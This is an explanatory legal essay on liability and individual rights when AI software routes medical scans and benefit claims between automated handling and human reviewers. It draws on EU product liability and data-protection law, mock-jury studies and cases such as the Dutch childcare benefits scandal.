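When a woman sues over a missed cancer, her prospects depend on where the routing policy sent her scan. Suppose three women from the running example go to court. Anna and Beth were screened when the threshold was set for the AI to keep 7,000 scans. The AI kept Anna's scan and cleared it. The policy deferred Beth's scan to a radiologist, who missed the tumour. Clara was screened after the manager raised coverage to 8,000, and the AI kept her scan, which would have gone to a radiologist before the change.

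Each woman could sue a doctor or the hospital for negligence, or bring a product claim against the software's maker. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient who alleges negligence in the United States or Germany must generally prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. American juries usually decide whether the care was reasonable after hearing each side's experts, while German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion is often decisive. In a product claim, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless.

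Hospitals can be easier to sue than doctors. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) notes that patients' claims against European hospitals usually fall under contract law, which typically presumes the hospital was at fault unless it proves it was careful. The details vary by country.

### A cancer on a kept scan

Anna has no realistic claim against a radiologist, because none saw her scan or had the job of looking at it. She could argue that the hospital was negligent to let software clear scans on its own, or that it chose the wrong product or threshold. The hospital would reply that it now misses 15 cancers instead of 18.

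One way to test that reply is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ multiplied by the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L.$$

The precaution here is to have doctors also read the scans the software kept. At 50 scans an hour, the speed the Swedish trial's researchers assumed, 7,000 scans take 140 hours. If doctors find 82% of cancers, they would catch about four of the five cancers in those scans, or roughly one every 35 hours. When doctors read everything, they find 82 cancers in 200 hours, or one every 2.4 hours. The hospital can therefore argue that the doctors' time is better used elsewhere, provided it did use that time elsewhere and had checked the software on its own patients and scanners. A hospital that used the software to cut staff would lose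 most of this defence.

Anna must also prove that the routing made a difference. A radiologist reading her scan might have had an 82% chance of finding the cancer, the average in the example. But cancers that the AI scores low may also be harder for people to see. In the data behind *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, doctors had found 63% of the cancers that the AI would have cleared at the higher threshold. Either figure would satisfy a court that asks whether a radiologist would more likely than not have found the cancer.

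Next, she has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped her. Some tumours grow so slowly or so fast that a year's delay changes little. A court that tests each step separately would require both detection and benefit from earlier treatment to be more than 50% likely. A court that assesses the chain as a whole would require earlier treatment to have had at least a 61% chance of helping if detection was 82% likely, or 79% if detection was 63% likely. According to Wei and colleagues, France, Italy and many American states soften this all-or-nothing result by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery.

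Anna's product claim depends on whether the software was defective, which under EU law means that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues note that an algorithm that overlooks a lesion might count as performing poorly rather than as unsafe. That distinction is hard to defend for software that clears scans alone, because only its accuracy protects the patient. Even so, one missed cancer doesn't prove a defect. At this threshold, the policy passes 95 of 100 cancers to doctors, and if the maker promised that rate, Anna is one of the five expected misses. Her claim would be stronger if she could show that the software misses more cancers than promised on scans like hers, such as those from a new type of scanner. The maker's device certificate would not prevent the claim, because a certified product can still be defective.

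### A cancer that the radiologist missed

Beth can sue the radiologist because a named person misread her scan, but an error is not automatically negligence. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the modern standard as what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. A court can therefore consider evidence about the radiologist's queue.

It may be hard to get a jury to take that evidence seriously. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality that they can see for themselves once someone points it out. The best way to counter this hindsight bias would be to mix the scan into an ordinary queue and see whether several radiologists who don't know about the lawsuit miss it too.

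The hospital employs the radiologist, so it would usually pay Beth whether the court finds that the radiologist was careless or that the hospital gave her too many scans. But the finding matters to the radiologist. To prove that the workload was to blame, Beth would have to show that the hospital staffed the service unreasonably and that a radiologist with a normal workload would have found the cancer. The evidence would be the rota, the number of scans the radiologist read that day and the time she spent on Beth's, all of which the hospital holds. Without that evidence, the court would see only a misread scan, and the radiologist would become the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

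A product liability claim by Beth looks weak, because the software was supposed to send suspicious scans to a doctor and it did. She might have a case if the maker had advertised that the software picks the best available reader, but it repeatedly sent this kind of scan to someone with a poor record of reading them. Under the new EU rules, a doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the patient, but Beth would first have to prove the defect.

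### A cancer missed because the threshold moved

Clara's claim against the hospital is the strongest of the three. The software should have stored her score, and if it lies between the old threshold and the new one, the manager's decision is the reason no radiologist read her scan. Doctors would have found six of the seven cancers among the extra 1,000 kept scans, so they would have had about an 86% chance of finding hers. Anna can't make this argument, because the AI would have kept her scan at either setting.

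The hospital's conduct is also harder to defend. Reading those 1,000 scans would have taken 20 hours and found six cancers. That is one every 3.3 hours, close to the amount of work per cancer that the hospital used to accept in ordinary screening. After the change, the hospital also missed more cancers than it had before it used any AI. German law could help Clara further. Wei and colleagues explain that it presumes causation after a gross treatment error likely to cause the injury, although a court would have to accept that a decision about a software setting can be a gross treatment error.

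The software company's false assurance to the manager is a weak defence for the hospital, which could have rerun old scans at the new setting before using it on patients. The assurance helps Clara's product claim more, because the way a maker presents its product affects how much safety people can expect from it. If the maker's instructions allowed any setting up to 8,000, the hospital was also using the software in a foreseeable way. If they didn't, and the hospital bypassed the limit, the maker has a good defence. The hospital may then be liable as the manufacturer, because the new rules can treat anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control as its manufacturer.

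Clara may win against both. Many legal systems would let her collect the full amount from either one, and the two would then settle their shares under the law on contribution and any terms in their contract.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Anna and Clara would both need records they don't have. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes some of them easier to get. It replaces rules from 1985 that produced few cases, partly because suing over complex products is expensive. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that counted 547 cases across 25 member states between 2000 and 2016.

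The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to slides on the German bill by the medical-technology association BVMed (2026), this covers software on a hospital's own computers and in the cloud, but not bare source code. A maker of routing software can therefore be liable without fault even if it never delivers a physical object.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that courts must be able to demand the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially. Anna could ask for her score, the threshold that day and the maker's test results for her type of scanner.

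Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose what the court ordered, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, the causal link or both are likely. The maker can rebut each presumption.

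For Anna, the provision on excessive difficulty is probably the most useful, because nobody can easily explain why a model gave her scan a low score. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, which an ordinary miss within the promised error rate doesn't do. The provision on safety requirements will matter more once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices. A court could then presume that the software was defective if its maker had breached the duty on accuracy.

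The rules may differ between countries even though the Directive is meant to make them uniform. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties". Finland also continues to exclude the development-risk defence, while Germany keeps it. This defence protects makers if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when they released the product. A maker whose model failed on a rare tumour type that no test set contained might therefore escape liability in Germany but not in Finland.

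The Directive helps much less against the hospital, so it changes almost nothing for Beth, whose case depends on the queue. Article 9 applies to the defendant in a product claim, and a hospital that only uses the software isn't normally a defendant in such a claim. National rules on evidence still govern access to the hospital's threshold decisions, rotas and reading times, and in some countries they give a patient few ways to get them.

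The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order users of high-risk AI, as well as providers, to disclose evidence. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right member who had led work on the AI Act amendments said that existing rules were enough. The Commission has not proposed a replacement.

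Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many will be late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline can't simply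 rely on it against a manufacturer.

The new rules also cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If the hospital in the example installed its software in 2025, all three women fall under the old law unless a later update was substantial enough to count as a new product. Under the new rules, the general ten-year limit on claims rises to 25 years when a personal injury is slow to appear, as a tumour on an unread scan may be.

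### How American jurors might judge the radiologist

In the United States, a jury might decide Beth's case, so it matters how jurors react to AI. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment. Participants read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The brain bleed case had 652 participants and the cancer case had 682.

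| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with a stated false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI had found than for missing it without AI. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist about the same as one who worked without AI, unless they learned how rarely the AI missed anything. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

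Jurors could misunderstand these rates. In the running example, 1% of women have cancer, so software that cleared scans at random would also have a false omission rate of 1%. A juror would therefore be wrong to take that figure as proof that even an excellent machine had missed the tumour. The false alarm rate would be more useful to Beth's radiologist. If jurors treated the deferral as the AI's warning that something was wrong, the radiologist's lawyer could point out that about 97% of those warnings were false, since 2,905 of the 3,000 deferred scans were healthy.

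In a follow-up study published in March 2026, the same group varied when the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had missed it. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI's alert, but only 53% found against one who had read it both before and after. A hospital could get this benefit by changing its procedure. But reading each deferred scan twice would mean 6,000 readings instead of 3,000 in the example, and this legal protection would use up much of the time that routing saves. As AJMC (2026) points out, nobody knows whether the second reading would help when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

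These experiments measured reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear experts, see the images and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before a trial. The pattern does extend beyond American juries, though. Tacconelli and colleagues gave 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians a story about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. When the AI had recommended standard care, all three groups rated a doctor who accepted the advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. On a seven-point scale, Americans gave average ratings of 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting, and German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference to the ratings. These results replicated the US findings of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen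 and Stremitzer, 2021).

A doctor who knows about these results has a reason to agree with the software, at least when it recommends ordinary care. Baird warned that this burdens patients, who undergo extra tests because a radiologist was afraid to overrule an alert.

### When the maker says that the customer decides

A software maker's natural defence is that its customer makes the decisions. *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over hiring software, is testing this defence. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He claims that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday says that it only supplies tools and that employers control the hiring.

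In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations are true, employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates, and its software took part in the decision rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates.

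Hiring software that rejects some applicants and passes the rest to a recruiter is a routing policy, and the judge's reasoning concerns the cases it keeps, which are the applicants it rejects itself. If no recruiter sees Mobley's application, Workday cannot easily say that a recruiter turned him down. It can say that the employer chose to use the tool and set its criteria. The maker of the hospital's screening software could make the same argument against Anna and Clara. The argument would be stronger against Clara, because the hospital chose the setting that harmed her.

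However, the theory may not apply to medicine. The claim against Workday was possible because American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. A patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

### Which rule makes people take more care?

In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the legal scholar Charlotte Tschider argues for moving liability away from the person who handles the case, because the people who choose the data, design the system and test it have far more control over its safety. Yet companies can defend themselves by blaming the user's mistake, and can limit their liability by contract. At worst, the human in the loop shields the company from liability, and nobody examines whether the technology was safe. Tschider proposes a statute imposing duties on design, testing, governance and feedback that both a regulator and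 injured people could enforce.

This fits Anna's case well and Beth's less well. If Beth's radiologist was careless, making the software company pay would not make the next radiologist read more carefully. Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

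Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show how liability can distort a doctor's judgement. The AI gives an answer without an explanation, and it is right with probability $p$. If the doctor disagrees and the AI was right, she bears the whole loss. If she agrees and the AI was wrong, she bears only a share $s$ of it, because she can say that a reasonable doctor would have trusted the software or that the software was defective. Agreeing costs her less whenever

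$$p > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

Suppose a doctor would bear the whole loss if she wrongly overrode the AI, but only half if she agreed with it and it was wrong. She is then better off agreeing with any AI that is right more than a third of the time. If she would bear the whole loss in both cases, the AI has to be right more than half the time. This calculation leaves out the doctor's own view of the scan. If she can see a tumour on a scan that the AI has called normal, the AI is very unlikely to be right about that scan, however accurate it is on average. The pressure to agree should therefore be greatest on doubtful scans, which a routing policy tends to defer to doctors. Hiding the AI's answer on those scans would remove the pressure.

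De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, also consider the developer's incentives. In their model, an expert such as a doctor gets a recommendation from an AI and can make an effort to check it. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the expert can't see how much it spends. If the expert pays for any harm, she checks as much as she should, but the developer has no reason to improve the AI. If the developer pays, it invests in accuracy, but the expert checks less and may use the AI partly to shift liability. Or she may avoid the AI, because she knows she won't bother to check its recommendation and fears for her reputation.

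In the model, the expert should be liable while human checking is still essential, but liability should move to the developer once the AI is accurate enough to do without checks. A better AI can make things worse by ending human checks while they are still useful, and the developer can end up investing less when people are better at checking. De Chiara and colleagues examine a compromise in which the developer pays only if the expert did her checks, but a court would need evidence that she had.

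The same liability rule doesn't have to apply to every scan. Nobody checks a kept scan, so making the doctor liable can't induce any care there, and the case for making the developer pay is strongest. On a deferred scan, the radiologist's care is what matters. But the model leaves out the hospital manager, who sets the threshold without reading scans or building software. If the developer paid for every cancer on a kept scan, a manager could raise coverage to 8,000, save 1,000 readings and leave the developer to pay for seven more cancers. The hospital would have to bear part of that cost or lose control of the threshold.

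### Makers that promise to pay

Some companies have offered to accept liability though no law requires it. Volvo said in 2015 that it would take full responsibility whenever its cars drove themselves. The maker of IDx-DR, the software that checks photographs of the retina, carries malpractice insurance and has accepted responsibility for the software's diagnoses. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do the same. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to investing in a better product, because the company will pay for the product's mistakes.

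A buyer can also learn something about quality from a promise to pay for failures, since a company with poor software would find the promise too expensive to keep. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, this works only if the payment is large enough. If a failure costs the client $v$ and she can prove it with probability $\theta$, the promised payment must be at least $v/\theta$ to compensate her fully on average. Missed cancers on kept scans are hard to trace. If patients could prove three in five of them, the maker would have to promise about 1.67 times the loss. Courts may treat the excess over the loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, and a small company may not have the money or insurance to pay.

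The wording of the promise also matters. A promise that covers "misdiagnosis by the software" would cover Anna but not Beth, to whom the software gave no diagnosis. It would cover Clara only if it applied at the setting the hospital had chosen. A hospital should also read the rest of the contract, because a maker can accept liability in one clause and require the hospital to reimburse it in another. The new Directive prevents makers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but not from bargaining over who ultimately pays.

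### A law that fixes the moment of handover

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible before and after a self-driving car hands control to a person. It applies to cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. The government aims to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

For each authorised car, the Act makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, answerable to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat while the system is on, the "user in charge", is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured, and must be fit to take over.

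If the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal that she must take control within a set period. To be authorised, a car must give the demand in a form she can perceive, allow enough time for her to prepare and take over, and keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also be able to deal with the situation safely if she doesn't respond, for example by stopping. Her immunity ends when she takes control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first. A crash two seconds after the signal is therefore not her offence if she was still within the period and hadn't touched the controls.

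The immunity covers criminal offences but not compensation. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the car's insurer compensate people injured while the car was driving itself, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find a defect in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The most useful idea for a clinic is that a handover takes time. In practice, a deferred scan now becomes the radiologist's responsibility when it enters her queue, even if 200 others are ahead of it. A similar rule could transfer responsibility only when she opens the scan, and only if her workload is below an agreed limit. Until then, the hospital would be liable for any delay. The Act's requirement for a safe fallback would also apply. The clinical equivalent of stopping the car is to hold back the woman's letter until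 a doctor is free. A policy that leaves new cases to the AI when the queue is full instead sends letters without waiting for a doctor.

Immunity would add little for kept scans, since a radiologist who never saw Anna's scan is not liable anyway. For deferred scans, driving is a weaker comparison. A driver who takes over sees the same road the car's sensors detected, and the car's data show who was in control when it crashed. A radiologist may have days to read a scan but know nothing about why it reached her, and an error may take two years to be discovered. The hospital would have to store the time of each handover, the score and the queue size for at least that long.

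The insurance rule is the most tempting to copy but the hardest to apply here. If an insurer had to pay for every cancer on a kept scan, Anna would not need to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. But a pedestrian struck by a car was healthy until the crash, whereas Anna already had cancer and the software delayed her diagnosis. At the 7,000 threshold, the insurer would pay five women, and doctors would probably have missed the cancer in one of them anyway. Paying her too may be justified if it spares the other four a lawsuit. The insurer would also have to know whom to charge. A carmaker decides where its car may drive itself, but in the example the hospital moved the threshold, so the insurer should recover Clara's compensation at least partly from the hospital.

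## What can people demand when software decides who reviews their case?

A lawsuit comes after the harm. Before that, people may want to know that software is choosing who reviews their case, get an explanation of the choice, or insist on human involvement. EU data protection law gives them some of these rights, but only when the software makes a decision about them. An office that uses a routing policy can argue that its software only passes files along and that the decisions come later.

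### Is being routed a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the person must also have explicitly consented to the use of that data, or a law must permit it for reasons of substantial public interest.

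In the leading case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, neither company would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

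A routing score usually affects the outcome less directly, because it determines who reviews a file rather than what they conclude. But the routing itself is fully automatic, since nobody checks where each file is sent. Whether Article 22 applies should therefore depend mostly on how much the routing affects the person.

### Cleared, investigated or made to wait

Anna, whose scan the AI kept and wrongly cleared, has the best argument that software decided about her. No person took part, and the letter ended her screening until the next round. Because of the all-clear, no doctor looked at a scan that showed cancer. The hospital might answer that an all-clear takes nothing away from her, but Article 22 doesn't require the effect to be unwelcome at the time.

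If that is right, the hospital needs each woman's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice, as well as a device certificate. If one woman in ten refused consent, doctors would have to read about 700 of the 7,000 scans that the AI would otherwise handle alone. Women who consented could still demand that a person look at their scans, and if all of them did, doctors would have to read all 7,000.

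Suppose Dina applies for a childcare benefit, and a model's risk score sends her application to a fraud investigator. The investigator makes the final decision, so the office can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. Dina could reply that investigators refuse nearly everyone the model sends them. That would resemble the evidence against SCHUFA but be ambiguous, because careful investigators would also refuse nearly everyone if the model were very accurate. She has a simpler argument if the office stops her payments as soon as the model selects her, because the selection then affects her significantly, whatever the investigator concludes.

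The office has one defence that SCHUFA lacked. The gap that worried the Court is smaller here because the office both runs the model and decides the claim, so it can't say that another company holds the explanation. The Court's concern that organisations could get round the rule by calling a score "preparatory" still applies.

Emil claims housing benefit. Software predicts that his claim will be complicated and puts it in a queue that takes four months instead of two weeks. Nobody suspects him of anything, and a caseworker will decide his claim. A few extra days would hardly count as a significant effect, but a delay that makes him lose his flat surely would. His argument under Article 22 is weaker if the software assigns claims only by queue length, because the Court explained the article largely by the risks of evaluating people's personal characteristics.

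### What an explanation has to contain

People subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, which didn't explain the result. The information it gave her even suggested she was creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but she was still trying to enforce that ruling more than five years later.

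In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest the result. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

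This approach suits Dina. The office could tell her that the model wouldn't have selected her if she had claimed the same number of childcare hours as the year before. She could then show that she had started a new job.

This kind of explanation suits a mammogram less well, because a woman can't act on being told that a differently shaded image would have scored higher. The AI kept Clara's scan only because the manager had raised coverage, so it is useful for her to know that a doctor would have read it under the old threshold. A hospital that explained only how her data affected the score would leave this out. The hospital's duty to describe the procedure it "actually applied" should cover the threshold too.

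When a policy chooses among several people, explaining its choice can expose another person's data. If the office sent Dina's file to one caseworker because a colleague makes more mistakes on such claims, a full explanation would reveal the colleague's record. The Court's procedure for trade secrets also covers other people's personal data, so a regulator or judge would have to decide how much Dina could learn.

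Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

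| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, cleared by the AI | Probably applies | Doesn't apply if the software is high-risk only as a medical device |
| Dina, sent to an investigator | Applies if selection stops her payments, and perhaps if refusal nearly always follows | Probably applies if the office refuses or cuts her benefit |
| Emil, put in a slow queue | Applies only if the delay is serious | Applies only if the delay is serious and the software is high-risk |

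So Article 86 helps Dina, whose case a person decided, but not Anna, whose case no person saw. Someone might still object that Dina's refusal rests on the investigator's findings, not the model's output. She could answer that the right covers the AI's role in the whole procedure, and that the model prompted the investigation.

Article 86 can still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, according to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc. Decisions like Dina's seem the best reason to agree. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge the result. Article 86 was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the duties for listed high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article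 86 before then.

### Proposed changes in the EU, and the UK's new rules

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when organisations may make them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objects that this abandons the general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticises the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

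The list of permitted cases would stay the same, so the bigger practical change may be to the exception for contracts. An automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank would then find it easier to justify software that refuses account applications. The change would matter less to a public benefits office, which usually relies on legislation, or to a hospital, which faces extra rules on health data.

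Member states resisted part of this. An April compromise keeps the prohibition but includes the looser reading of "necessary" in the introductory text, according to an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) also restores the wording about a right. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

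Another part of the package could make the routing harder to discover. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests for personal data when people make them for purposes other than data protection. A hospital might invoke this if Anna asked for her score because she wanted to sue. The Council's May draft would instead require the organisation to show that the person making the request had an abusive intention. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports that a trade union institute's study concludes the package would weaken workers' rights, and notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights.

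The UK has already changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. The Act gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, provided they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use health data remain restricted, so Anna would keep most of her argument. Dina would have to persuade a British court that selection is itself a decision, and the SCHUFA judgment would not bind that court.

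### When selection does the harm

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen to people in Dina's position. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why the model had flagged a file. The authority suspended payments to the people it selected and subjected them to hostile investigations.

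An official who gets a flagged file without a reason for the flag has to look for anything that might be wrong. In the Netherlands, a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Small mistakes like these are presumably common among all families, so whoever chose which files to check largely chose which families would be ruined. Finding mistakes in the flagged files would also have made the model look accurate, even if other families made just as many. Only checks on randomly chosen files could have shown whether flagged families made more mistakes than others.

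The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, cancelled many of their debts and later added payments for their children, though many families waited years for a full assessment. The model didn't cause all of the harm, because many families came under suspicion through investigations of entire childcare agencies. But the finding of discrimination shows that an authority's way of choosing whom to investigate can be unlawful even when a person makes the final decision.

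Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has relied on a similar defence. It uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024, The Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model wrongly selected. The department hadn't tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision on payment.

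That reassurance is incomplete. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, and 100 of each group's claims are fraudulent. The model sends 300 claims from one group and 600 from the other to investigators, including all the fraudulent ones, and the investigators never make a mistake. No honest person loses any money in the end, but 200 honest people in one group and 500 in the other have to produce documents and wait, perhaps without money for food. Better investigators can't reduce that difference, because it comes from how the model selects claims for investigation.

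### Rules that work in one direction

Some laws let software approve requests but leave denials to a person. Under German data protection law, an insurer can settle a claim automatically if it grants the customer's request. California applied the same idea to health insurers in SB 1120, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2025. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers any algorithm or software tool, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program is too simple to be AI.

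Such a rule makes refusals more expensive than approvals, which should shift mistakes in the patient's favour. But insurers will pay for some unnecessary treatment. Reviewers may also come to treat every file they receive as a likely refusal, because the software has already approved the easy ones.

The ban on delay could protect someone in Emil's position, but its limits are unclear. If software approves most requests within seconds, every request it passes to a doctor takes longer. If that extra time counted as delay, the law would forbid the human review it requires, so "delay" presumably means more than the time a prompt review takes.

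Protecting patients in breast screening would require the opposite rule. The dangerous mistake is a wrongful all-clear, so the software could recall a woman by itself, but only a doctor could clear her. Doctors would then have to read all 7,000 scans that the AI now handles without them. A rule modelled on SB 1120 that required a doctor only for recalls would protect the hospital's budget but not the patients whose cancer the software missed.

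One-way rules also wouldn't have stopped the selection in the Dutch case. Families could go without payments even if the model couldn't refuse anyone, because the office suspended payments once a family was selected. To protect Dina, a one-way rule would have to treat a suspended payment as a refusal.

### Does a signature mean that someone reviewed the case?

The American insurer Cigna already had doctors sign its refusals. In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described PxDx, a system that compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the treatment and diagnosis didn't match, a company doctor could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each,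 or about 100 hours in total.

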